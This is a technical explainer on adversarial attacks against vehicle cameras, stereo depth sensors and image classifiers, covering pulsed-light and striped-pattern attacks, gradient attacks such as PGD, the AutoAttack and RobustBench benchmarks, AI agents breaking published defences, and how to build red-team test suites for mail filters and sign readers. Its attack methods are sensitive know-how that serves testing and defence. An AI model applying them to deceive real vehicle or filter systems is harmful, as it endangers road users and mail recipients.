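The researchers also tested a comma 3X, a device that adds the driver assistance software openpilot to a car. The car was parked outdoors, with the pulsed light three metres in front of the camera. In 23% of frames, the area around a traffic cone was at least 50% darker than without the light. The areas around a speed limit sign and a pedestrian became brighter, with glare nearby. The display normally showed a green path when the road was clear and a red one when an object blocked it, but under the pulsed light it showed no path.

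Domeke and colleagues couldn't see openpilot's internal detections, so the missing path doesn't show that it failed to detect the cone or the pedestrian. They also didn't test whether a moving car would brake or steer wrongly. In their simulations, the effect dropped sharply beyond about ten metres and was weak in daylight. A car at 50 km/h covers ten metres in about 0.7 seconds, so a roadside light would have little time to affect it.

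The proposed defence compares the exposures before merging them and discards one that is inconsistent with the others. In 756 simulated night scenes, it found the corrupted exposure every time and never rejected a clean one. The median brightness error fell from 60.5% to 12.6%.

This test was easy in some respects, because the software always had three exposures and the researchers corrupted only the longest. If a flash affected all three, there might be no good exposure left. Ordinary flickering lights could also make the software discard useful data. The prototype, which the researchers hadn't tried to make fast, took about 109 milliseconds per image, while a camera recording 30 frames per second delivers a new one every 33 milliseconds.

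### Stripes that shift an obstacle

Some vehicles and robots use two cameras side by side to estimate distance. Software finds the same point in both images and measures how far it has shifted. The distance $Z$ is

$$Z = \frac{fB}{d},$$

where $B$ is the distance between the cameras, $f$ is their focal length in pixels and $d$ is the shift in pixels, called the disparity. Nearby objects shift more than distant ones.

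If two cameras are 0.3 metres apart and have a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a shift of 15 pixels between their images means the object is 20 metres away. If the object has identical stripes five pixels apart, the software may match a stripe in one image with its neighbour in the other. It would then measure a shift of 20 or 10 pixels and place the object 15 or 30 metres away.

The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes tests of this weakness on several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. In a driving scenario, researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The following car's perception system underestimated the distance to part of that vehicle by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The team used simulations and a real vehicle at a controlled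 test site, but the announcement does not report the size of the distance error or how often the car reacted.

Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, points out that fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same error without an attacker. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to fix the error even if deliberate attacks are rare.

Other research supports the basic finding. *DepthVanish* (2025) reports that printed striped patches misled a commercial Intel RealSense depth camera in real conditions. In *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025), a specially textured object caused a complete set of driving software to miss obstacles and plan faulty paths. For *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025), researchers drove a ground robot towards printed patches, with its cameras 1.8 metres above the ground, about as high as on an SUV. The robot had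 no separate distance sensor, so the researchers had to estimate the correct depth from the camera images.

The Florida team changed conventional algorithms to recognise repeated patterns and avoid choosing a wrong match. It also modified the AI models to respond differently to such patterns. The university doesn't report how well either defence worked. Even when the software recognises that several matches are equally plausible, it needs other evidence, such as the object's edges or data from a different sensor, to identify the right one.

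### When a second sensor helps

A second camera isn't necessarily an independent check. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), researchers placed a scratched glass cover over one lens of an Intel RealSense camera and left the other clean. The camera combines both images into a single distance estimate, so an error in one can spoil the result. With the scratched cover on, its estimates showed a false surface much closer than the real scene. During the day, two defences left roughly 30% to 45% of the error.

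Radar and lidar, which uses laser light, measure distance without matching stripes between two images, so they could reveal a false distance from a pair of cameras. They could also detect a pedestrian when pulsed light has ruined the camera image. But as Domeke and colleagues note, these sensors may not recover lane markings, the content of signs or which traffic light is on. If a projection hides the face of a stop sign, lidar may still detect a flat object on a post, but that alone doesn't show that the car must stop.

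Some attacks fool more than one type of sensor at once. Gupta and Passerone describe a patch that hid pedestrians from both visible-light and infrared detectors, and 3D-printed objects used to attack cameras and lidar at the same time. In another attack, researchers sent the lidar false signals that matched the camera image, so comparing the two sensors didn't expose the attack.

When sensors disagree, the car has to decide which to trust. If it brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, false obstacles are easier to create, as with the ten detectors in *AdROD*. But if it brakes only when both report one, fooling one sensor is enough to hide a real obstacle. Domeke and colleagues add that a car may keep relying on a damaged camera image because the data still arrive in the correct format and nothing signals a fault.

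Comparing successive images can reveal some of these attacks. The software should flag a stop sign that disappears as the car approaches it, or a vehicle that suddenly seems five metres closer. Brightness that jumps from frame to frame could reveal pulsed light, although tunnels and oncoming headlights also cause sudden changes. But like the faster version of *AdROD*, such checks miss a sign that was hidden from the start. They also miss camera data that someone has been altering ever since the car started.

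## Standard attack sets for measuring image classifiers

Tests on cars and cameras use different distances, lighting and equipment, so their success rates are hard to compare. For classifiers that work on image files, researchers share a test suite called AutoAttack, which runs four attack programs on a classifier. RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks classifiers by robust accuracy, the share of images they still classify correctly under attack.

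Robust accuracy counts all images, including those the classifier got wrong before the attack. If the classifier gets 90 of 100 unaltered images right and 60 right under attack, its robust accuracy is 60%. The attack success rate counts only the images it originally got right, so it is 30 out of 90, or 33%.

### Following the gradient

A neural network learns by reducing its loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The gradient of the loss shows how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and training adjusts the weights to lower it. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient for the image's pixels to find which changes to the image would raise the loss.

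The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big).$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $\nabla_x L$ is its gradient with respect to the pixels of the image $x$, and $\varepsilon$ is the most that any pixel value may change. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so each pixel value goes up or down by $\varepsilon$. For a linear classifier with two classes, this is the worst change within that limit, because the pixel weights don't depend on the image.

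In a neural network, the gradient changes along the way, and a direction that raises the loss at first may soon lower it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many smaller steps and computes the gradient again after each one:

$$x^{(k+1)} = P_S\Big(x^{(k)} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{(k)}), y)\big)\Big).$$

The step size is $\eta$, and the projection $P_S$ moves any pixel value outside the permitted set $S$ to the nearest value in it. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 100 and may change by up to 8, so it must stay between 92 and 108. Three upward steps of 3 would take it to 109, so the projection returns it to 108. If the gradient then changes sign, the next step takes it down to 105. The one-step method would have moved the pixel directly to 108 and left it there.

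PGD usually finds far more errors, but the one-step method is quick and still common. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026), for example, uses it as the main gradient-based test in a security audit that AI agents carry out.

### Why 8/255?

Image files usually store the brightness of each colour in a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. A limit of 8/255 lets each number change by up to 8, or about 3% of the full range. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues explain in *RobustBench* (2020) that researchers choose such limits so that the image's true class should stay the same.

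RobustBench uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and 4/255 for ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers commonly allow 0.3 for the handwritten digits of MNIST, almost ten times the CIFAR-10 limit, probably because a black-and-white digit remains legible through a lot of grey.

The exact limit is a convention, but it greatly affects the result. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports that one CIFAR-10 classifier had a robust accuracy of 42.6% at a limit of 4/255 and 6.4% at 8/255.

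### Four attacks in one suite

PGD's success depends on its step size, and a tester who chooses a bad one may conclude that a weak classifier is robust. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that testers don't have to choose any settings. Its first two parts are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. They start with large steps, halve the step size when progress stalls, and continue from the best image found so far.

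The first part uses the standard loss, cross-entropy, which can fail when a network is extremely confident. For example, if a network gives three classes scores of 10, 6 and 2, the first class has a probability of about 98%. Multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change the network's decisions, but it pushes that probability so close to 100% that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. The attack then has no direction to follow, even though the network is no harder to fool.

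The second part avoids this by using a loss based on a ratio of score differences. In its basic form, the loss for these scores is

$$-\frac{10-6}{10-2} = -0.5,$$

and it is still −0.5 if the scores are 1,000, 600 and 200. This part also aims for up to nine wrong classes in turn. On one CIFAR-10 classifier, the first part left a robust accuracy of 89.5%, and the second reduced it to zero.

The third part, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error and succeeds if that change is within the limit. It uses gradients differently from PGD, so it sometimes works where PGD fails.

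The fourth part, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that move the classifier's scores closer to a mistake. A suite needs an attack like this because a classifier can have useless gradients and still be easy to fool. On another CIFAR-10 classifier, which was 79.3% accurate on unaltered images, FAB had no effect. The two versions of PGD reduced the accuracy to 40.0% and 32.3%, and Square Attack reduced it to 20.4%.

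AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. On that last classifier, 18.5% of images were robust by this measure, a smaller share than under any single attack, because the attacks didn't all fool the same images.

### Defences that only seemed to work

For years, teams that proposed a defence against adversarial examples chose their own attacks to test it. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, on 49 published models, 48 had a lower robust accuracy than their developers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The most extreme case was an MNIST classifier that fell from a reported 64% to zero. For the one model that did as well as reported, the developers had used an attack with 180 restarts, which takes much more computation than AutoAttack.

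Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, had already found an important reason for such failures. They examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference, all without formal proofs, whose developers had argued that they worked even against an attacker with full knowledge of the model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that they made the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. The researchers defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, within the limits the developers had set.

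A defence can obscure the gradient in three ways. Some defences include a step such as rounding, where a tiny change in the input usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero or missing. Others add randomness, so the gradient points in a different direction each time. Still others pass the image through such a long chain of calculations that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes enormous.

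An attacker can often get around these obstacles by estimating a useful gradient. One defence randomly resized each image and added a border before classifying it. Its developers tested it against an attack that used a small set of fixed resizings, and the classifier kept 32.8% accuracy. They called a search over many more resizings "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues instead averaged the gradient over the random changes, much as the stop sign attacks averaged over many views, and accuracy dropped to zero.

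Another defence converted each pixel's brightness into a row of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples, it appeared to keep 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, below the 47% of a model that used adversarial training alone. Adding the conversion lowered accuracy because the network had trained against a weak attack and failed against a stronger one.

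Athalye and colleagues also list signs that a test has failed to find the errors. PGD should do at least as well as a single-step attack, and an attacker who knows the model should do at least as well as one who doesn't. If the tester removes the limit on changes, the attack should always succeed, since it could then replace the whole image. If any of these conditions doesn't hold, the attack probably needs improvement.

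### Attacks made for one defence

Athalye and colleagues recommend testing every defence with an adaptive attack. The tester designs the attack after the defence is complete, using everything known about how the defence works and staying only within the limits of the threat model.

Many developers followed this advice, but often not thoroughly enough. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, defeated all 13 recent defences they examined, although the developers had tried their own adaptive attacks. The defences used different strategies, and no single attack would have defeated them all. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and need careful tuning for each defence.

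A fixed attack suite may test some future defences poorly, because its designers can't foresee them all. RobustBench deals with this partly by excluding the defences that AutoAttack is least able to test. A classifier must generally have usable gradients, give the same answer every time for the same image, and not run an optimisation while classifying it. These rules make the scores more reliable, but the leaderboard can't show whether an excluded defence works.

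Even a classifier that follows the rules can get too high a score. One model had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.5%. Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack 30 times from different random starting points, instead of once, and got 7.4%. AutoAttack had exposed most of the overestimate, but its result was still more than twice as high as the one from the repeated attack.

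AutoAttack now warns users if Square Attack lowers the robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient-based attacks have finished, because this suggests that the gradients may be misleading. RobustBench invites outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks, partly because developers can tune new defences, knowingly or not, to resist AutoAttack's four attacks. It lists the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found.

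### How robust are the best models?

RobustBench offers many of its ranked models for download. Croce and colleagues publish a list of these models, in which the best CIFAR-10 model dates from 2024 and the best ImageNet model comes from a paper first released in December 2023. The full leaderboard includes some models that are not on this list, so higher scores may exist. As of August 2025, the project's code had last changed on 31 March 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software.

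| Images and model | Accuracy, unaltered | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, most robust model | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary model | 94.78% | 0% |
| ImageNet, most robust model | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.52% | 0% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 with adversarial training | 64.02% | 34.96% |

Under attack, the ordinary models misclassify every image. The most robust ones still lose 20 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 19 on ImageNet, where the attack may change each pixel only half as much. One of the best models from 2019 had a robust accuracy of 59.53% on CIFAR-10, so progress has been real but slow.

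In the table, ResNet-50, a common type of network, is 12.5 points less accurate on unaltered ImageNet images with adversarial training than without it. On CIFAR-10, the most robust version of a network called WideResNet-28-10 is only 2.6 points less accurate on unaltered images than the version without adversarial training. The most robust ImageNet model seems to be more accurate on unaltered images than the ordinary one, but this comparison is unfair because the two have different designs.

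### Training on the worst case

The models at the top of RobustBench mostly use adversarial training. In the version that Madry and colleagues published in 2018, it solves two problems, one inside the other:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x'), y\big)\Big].$$

For each training image $x$, PGD searches the permitted set for the altered version $x'$ with the highest loss. The training program then adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to lower that loss and repeats the process with the new weights.

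Adversarial training has held up better than most other defences. Athalye and colleagues couldn't disprove the claims made for either of the two defences in their study that used it. AutoAttack later reduced the robust accuracy of Madry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model only from 47.0% to 44.0%.

Training on images altered by PGD takes more computing time than ordinary training. If PGD takes ten steps per image, each round of training needs about eleven gradient calculations instead of one. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that the method still scales poorly to large models and reduces accuracy on unaltered images, and that its protection doesn't carry over to other kinds of attack.

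Adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of image damage, but fog is an extreme exception. RobustBench's documentation compares an ordinary CIFAR-10 model with three adversarially trained ones on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary model gets 74.4% right, and the other three get between 22.0% and 38.8%. A developer of a car's sign reader would therefore need to test fog separately.

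Robust accuracy also varies between classes. Croce and colleagues found that the CIFAR-10 models trained to resist small changes to every pixel had especially low robust accuracy on deer. A road-sign classifier with good average robust accuracy could likewise do badly on one important sign.

### When a proof is possible

An attack can show that a classifier makes an error, but a failed attack doesn't prove that no error exists. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound, because a better attack could lower it. Certified methods give a lower bound by proving that no permitted change can alter the class:

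$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

The proof is easy for a linear classifier. With 1,000 features and an average absolute weight of 0.5, changing each feature by up to 0.005 can lower the score by at most $1{,}000 \times 0.5 \times 0.005 = 2.5$. An input that scores 3 above the threshold therefore stays above it under every such change, including those nobody has tried. If each feature may change by up to 0.01, the score can fall by 5 and the guarantee no longer holds.

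For neural networks, calculating robustness exactly soon becomes too slow, so certified methods use conservative estimates. These often seriously underestimate a network's robustness, especially if its developers didn't train it with certification in mind. When they do, the certified accuracy can be very close to the accuracy measured under attack. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST classifier with a certified accuracy of 93.32%, and AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%. The true robust accuracy lies between the two, so even a perfect attack could fool at most another 0.64% of the images.

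But handwritten digits are an easy case. In 2020, certified methods couldn't match adversarial training on CIFAR-10 when larger changes to the images were allowed. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* concludes that in 2026 no single defence yet works on large models, comes with a proof and withstands the range of attacks real systems face.

A proof that a classifier is robust covers only a specified set of changes to the input, so an attack that uses other changes can succeed without contradicting the proof. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes a successful attack on certified defences, called Shadow Attack.

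### Can AI agents do the testing?

Adaptive attacks take experts a lot of time, so automating them would greatly reduce the work needed for thorough tests. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measured how well AI agents could attack published image defences. It used 24 defences that experts had rewritten as exercises and 51 in their original, often messy research code. A defence counted as broken if the agent cut its accuracy to less than half of that on unaltered images.

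| Agent | Exercises broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two Claude models did almost equally well on the exercises, but the newer one broke more than twice as many real defences. A test using only the exercises would have missed most of this improvement.

A model that counts as "broken" by this rule can still resist some attacks. One such model in Croce and Hein's study, which was adversarially trained, had an accuracy of 84.4% on unaltered images and 41.4% under AutoAttack, so it resisted the attacks on almost half of the images it otherwise classified correctly.

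Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that a fixed program can't adapt to every defence, but an AI agent can read a defence's code and write a new attack for it. The agents tested in 2025 could do this for about a third of the real defences. The models available in late 2026 are far more capable, but nobody appears to have published a repeat of the test with them. In *Claudini* (2026), which covers attacks on language models instead of image classifiers, AI agents developed new methods that outperformed more than 30 existing ones. The 2025 figures therefore probably understate what agents can do now.

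### What a pixel limit leaves out

A white sticker on a black surface can change a pixel by up to 255 levels, about 32 times the CIFAR-10 limit of 8. Any sticker that a driver would notice exceeds that limit, so a model's place on the leaderboard is weak evidence of how it would handle stickers. Croce and colleagues named stickers and similar patches as a possible subject for a future leaderboard.

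Text would need a different kind of limit than images. Changing one letter turns "not due" into "now due", which reverses the meaning of a message about a bill. A spammer, however, can add a hundred innocent words without changing the offer. A limit on the number of changed characters would allow the one-letter change and forbid the added words, although only the added words are a valid test of a spam filter.

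AutoAttack needs a model's scores and gradients, which a carmaker's closed software doesn't provide. Even with full access, a tester couldn't use a robust accuracy of 74% to work out how often a car would miss a stop sign, because the car's memory or map may correct some of the model's errors and a dazzled camera can cause others.

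## Designing a red-team test suite for a classifier in service

A team that runs a mail filter or builds a car's sign reader needs to know how the whole product behaves under attack, not just how its model ranks on a leaderboard. The team can look inside the system and test it without asking permission, unlike researchers who test closed products from outside. An outside red team should get permission, preferably in writing, that lists the accounts, vehicles and dates it covers.

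In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) list the mistakes that had most often spoiled earlier tests of defences. They warn against following the list blindly, because a useless defence could probably satisfy every item and some of the strongest defences don't. They also advise anyone who has built a defence to try as hard as possible to break it. Few people enjoy doing that to their own work, so a company may get better results from testers who didn't build the filter.

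### Which error would do harm?

Most of a classifier's possible errors don't matter much. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a malware detector whose owners care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless. For a mail filter, the harmful error might be a fake invoice that reaches the inbox of someone who can approve payments. The team then has to check what arrives in that inbox, since a low spam score from one model isn't enough to count as a failure of the filter.

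Carlton and Eshete (2023), in *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Management Profile for Traffic Sign Recognition*, suggest ranking risks by adding a likelihood score from 1 to 4 and an impact score from 1 to 3. A minor error that is certain to happen scores 4 + 1 = 5. A major but merely possible one, such as a misread sign that could cause a crash, scores 2 + 3 = 5, so both count as "high". Hamon and Junklewitz describe risk as likelihood multiplied by impact, which would give 4 and 6 and put the possible crash first. Neither calculation is precise, since nobody knows how likely a deliberate attack is. The scores can help a team decide what to test first, but not whether the product is safe enough to release. Vassilev and colleagues, writing for NIST, don't recommend any level of acceptable risk, because it depends so much on the application.

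### From the input path to a threat model

The team next draws the input path and marks every point where an outsider could change something. For email, that includes the text, attachments and sender's address. For a sign reader, it includes the sign's surface and the light that falls on it, and perhaps the cable behind the camera. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the catalogue of attacks that also records the Proofpoint case, counts access to the physical surroundings as one kind of access to a model, so the drawing should include an attacker who has a sticker and no computer skills.

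The team can then write the threat model. For a mail filter, it might describe a sender who wants a fake invoice delivered to the inbox, knows how the filter works but can't see its scores, can change anything in the message except the payment request, and can send 100 trial messages to their own account. Carlini and colleagues insist on this precision because without it no experiment could disprove a claim of robustness.

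They also advise testers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. A team may keep a small secret, such as a random number the filter draws afresh for each message, but only if the team can replace it easily and an attacker can't work it out from the filter's answers. A fixed list of suspicious words fails the second condition because a patient sender can discover the words by trial and error.

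### Choosing changes from published cases

Published cases are a good source of input changes to test. MITRE (2023) names internal red teaming as one of the purposes of its ATLAS catalogue. One case in the catalogue involved losses of more than $77 million after an attack on a face recognition system used by a foreign tax authority. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 20 new case studies and a switch to monthly updates, so a team that copied the list two years ago should look again.

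ATLAS labels each technique by the evidence behind it, as MITRE's *Updates* (2025) explains. "Feasible" techniques have worked in research, "demonstrated" ones in a realistic exercise, and "realized" ones in a real attack. The entry for evading an AI model is labeled "realized", but it covers everything from disguised malware to deepfakes, so the label doesn't mean that anyone has attacked a car with an altered sign.

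Hamon and Junklewitz suggest checking whether a tester can reproduce a published attack and whether a real attacker could carry it out. An attack that needs the model's exact parameters and perfect light can go at the bottom of the test list, but it should stay there even if one tester can't reproduce it, since an attacker may have more time.

The variety of attacks in a test suite matters more than the number. Carlini and colleagues point out that running two nearly identical attacks is less useful than running one of them and something different. A team testing a mail filter learns more from one list of innocent words, one set of misspellings and one set of messages with invisible characters than from ten lists of innocent words, which all test the same kind of change.

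For text, *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents a method called CheckList. The tester makes a grid with a row for each skill the model needs, such as coping with typos or understanding "not", and a column for each of three types of test. The three types are listed below, with examples for a mail filter.

| Type of test | What the tester does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | Writes a simple message with an obvious answer | A plain request for a password is phishing |
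| Invariance | Makes a change that shouldn't affect the answer | A phishing message with a typo is still phishing |
| Directional expectation | Makes a change that should move the score one way | Adding a password request shouldn't make a message look safer |

The grid helps people think of tests they would otherwise miss. Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. Those without help found 2.2 significant bugs on average, while those with a list of skills and templates for writing examples found 6.2. A Microsoft team tried CheckList on its own commercial model, which judges whether a text is positive or negative. The model had already been tested and repaired many times, but in about five hours the team found many bugs it hadn't known about.

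CheckList's templates produce ordinary variations of an input, while an attacker searches for one that fools the classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues state that CheckList can't be used directly for worst-case security problems. Invariance tests check only that the answer stays the same after a change, not that it is correct, so a filter that delivers every message to the inbox would pass them all. A security team should therefore use only originals whose correct class it knows.

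### Do people still give the original answer?

Many published spam tests never established whether the altered messages still worked as spam. A team can avoid this problem by showing the altered inputs to people before counting failures.

The readers shouldn't know which messages have been altered or what the filter decided. They should see the messages in a normal mail program, mixed with unaltered ones, and answer a practical question, such as what the sender wants them to do. They should see a road sign for about as long as a driver would. Carlton and Eshete suggest comparing the system with a human on accuracy and the time needed to identify the sign. If people misread the sign too, the test case isn't an adversarial example.

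An accurate measure of how often altered messages get past the filter requires checking the caught messages too, because the changes can make messages in either group unreadable. Suppose 49 of 980 altered messages get past the filter, and readers find that 9 of the 49 no longer make sense. Subtracting those 9 from the 49 gives 40 out of 980, or 4.1%. If readers check all 980 and reject 80, including the 9, the correct figure is 40 out of 900, or 4.4%. The difference is small here, but it would be large for a change that garbles half of the messages. A team that can't check every message can check a random sample from each group.

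### A worked example for a mail filter

A team might send 1,000 spam messages through its filter, which catches 980. The team then makes the same kind of change to every message and, after readers confirm that all of them are still spam, sends them again.

| | Caught after the change | Missed after the change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught before | 931 | 49 | 980 |
| Missed before | 6 | 14 | 20 |
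| Total | 937 | 63 | 1,000 |

The attack success rate is 49 out of 980, or 5%. A team that compared only the totals would see the catch rate fall from 98.0% to 93.7%, a drop of 4.3 percentage points. That understates the damage, because the classifier also caught six altered messages whose originals it had missed. Comparing each altered message with its original avoids this problem.

The unaltered messages are one control. Another is a random change of the same size, such as adding the same number of randomly chosen words. If random changes get 10 of the 980 messages past the filter, roughly 39 of the 49 evasions depended on the attacker's choice of words. Most of the sticker studies lacked this comparison.

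The team should also make the same change to legitimate mail. If the filter wrongly blocks one of 2,000 legitimate messages before the change and 21 after it, then it is catching some of the altered spam only because it reacts to the change. Whether that is a problem depends on how often honest senders write this way.

Rare false alarms are hard to measure. Even if the filter blocked none of the 2,000 legitimate messages, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.15%, about 375 times Microsoft's limit of one in 250,000. To show that a filter meets that limit, a team would need around 750,000 independent legitimate messages with no false alarms. Most of these would have to come from normal traffic, with suitable privacy protections.

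The team should decide before the test whether a 5% evasion rate is acceptable, because anyone who has just measured 5.0% will be tempted to accept it. It should also decide whether the pass mark applies to the measured rate or to the highest rate plausibly consistent with the data. With 49 evasions among 980 independent messages, the true rate could be as high as about 6.3%. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5%, the test would need to find no more than 37 evasions among the 980 messages.

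The pass mark also needs to cover accuracy on unaltered mail, so that a filter fails if it loses legitimate messages such as job offers, even if it catches every altered one. Carlini and colleagues note that if attacks are very unlikely and their consequences mild, it may not be worth accepting any loss of accuracy on normal inputs.

### What the numbers can prove

A test without failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$ and the tests are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$. The usual one-sided 95% bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

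$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For larger numbers of tests this is close to $3/n$.

| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

By this calculation, an altered sign that failed in all three of Wang and colleagues' runs with a production car could still work on up to 63% of approaches. Such a high rate is unlikely in general, given the many failures on different cars and signs, but it remains possible for a particular car and sign.

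The table assumes independent tests, and a thousand variants of ten messages are not a thousand independent tests. If a filter recognises the sender's imitated logo, it will probably catch all 100 variants of that message. Statisticians estimate the effective number of tests with

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is the number of variants per original and $\rho$ measures how strongly results within a group agree, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). With 1,000 tests, 100 variants per original and $\rho = 0.1$, the effective number is only about 92. With no failures, the bound is then 3.2% instead of 0.3%. If all the variants of a message stand or fall together, the team has really run ten tests and the bound is 26%. Collecting 300 messages from different campaigns is more work than generating 1,000 variants, but much better evidence.

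When a suite tests several kinds of change, Carlini and colleagues recommend counting a message as a success for the attacker if any of the changes gets it through, as AutoAttack does with images. Separate success rates for each kind of change don't show how many different messages get through in total. Suppose each of three kinds gets 49 of the 980 messages through. An attacker who can choose among the three succeeds 5% of the time if they are the same 49 messages, but 15% of the time (147 of 980) if they are all different.

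A confidence bound applies only to messages like those in the sample, altered in the same way, and an attacker can use other messages or other changes. Random testing is also a poor way to find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in a billion cases. An attacker who searches for the fault may find it much sooner, so a suite needs adaptive attacks as well as a fixed collection of test cases.

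### Testing the whole product and keeping the failures

The team should run the suite through the complete product, with the settings and preparation steps that customers get. For a mail filter, this includes normalisation, the sender checks and the rules that move a message to the junk folder. The team should also record which layer caught each message. Otherwise the filter may pass because it blocked the test messages for coming from an unknown server, and nobody will notice that the text classifier missed them all.

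A suite can also miss errors because the suite itself is faulty. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying new attacks on a model known to be weak, or on one the testers have deliberately broken. If an attack fails there, its failure against the real product is weak evidence that the product is robust. A mail team could keep an old version of its filter for this purpose.

Good records make the tests repeatable. When Athalye and colleagues examined published defences in 2018, they spent five times as long rebuilding them as testing their security. NIST's *Dioptra*, released as free software in July 2024, is meant to prevent such wasted work by saving snapshots of the models and data in an experiment and keeping a history of every run. It can also give a red team controlled access to a model. The team still has to judge which attacks are realistic and whether a person would still recognise the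 message. The description of version 1.1.0 lists finer access controls as "coming soon", so a team with sensitive test cases would have to restrict access to them in some other way.

The team should turn every confirmed failure into a regression test and run it again after each change to the product. Software developers have long done this with ordinary bugs. The Microsoft team that tried CheckList was already adding examples to its benchmarks after each repair. If a team retrains its filter often, these tests can reveal that an old weakness has come back.

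Inputs that have already fooled a classifier are less useful for measuring progress. Suppose the team keeps the 49 messages that evaded its filter, retrains the filter and finds that it now catches 40 of them. That result exaggerates the improvement because the team chose only messages that the old filter had missed. Almost any change to the filter would catch some of them, and it might also let through other messages that the old filter caught. The team needs a fresh set of messages, altered in the same way, to see whether the attack success rate has fallen.

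If the 49 messages go into the training data, the filter may also just learn to recognise them. Carlini and colleagues warn that testing with the same attack used in training is likely to overstate robustness. It is safest to keep whole campaigns out of training, rather than a few variants of each message, because a filter that has seen 90 variants will probably recognise the other ten.

### Sketch of a suite for a sign reader

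A sign-reader suite follows the same steps, but each test takes longer and the conditions vary more.

| Factor | Possible choices | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Sign type | Stop, low speed limit, high speed limit | One car missed altered stop signs but not altered speed limits |
| Distance | The whole approach, recorded in sections | The car must recognise the sign while it can still react |
| Speed | Slow, urban, faster road | A faster car has fewer chances to detect the sign and needs longer to stop |
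| Light | Sun, cloud, night | Some alterations and projections work only in certain light |

Three sign types, three speeds and three kinds of light give 27 combinations. Each needs an unaltered sign, a randomly altered one and a deliberately altered one, which makes 81 test conditions. The unaltered sign should be printed at the same quality as the altered ones, so that poor printing can't explain a failure. Three runs per condition take 243 drives, which is feasible, but 300 runs per condition would take 24,300 drives, or more than 2,000 hours at five minutes per drive.

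Simulation can cover most of this grid. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tested how well five object detectors recognised a stop sign in a driving simulator. After a control run at 30 mph in clear weather, they combined three levels of each of five conditions (cloud, rain, fog and two sun angles) with four degrees of obstruction, giving $3^5 \times 4 = 972$ scenarios. A second round of 1,056 scenarios added harsher weather and more obstacles, including graffiti and adversarial patches. Poor light, from fog or a low sun, reduced recognition the most, and obstructions reduced it further. A limited set of runs with a real vehicle also showed poorer recognition in difficult conditions.

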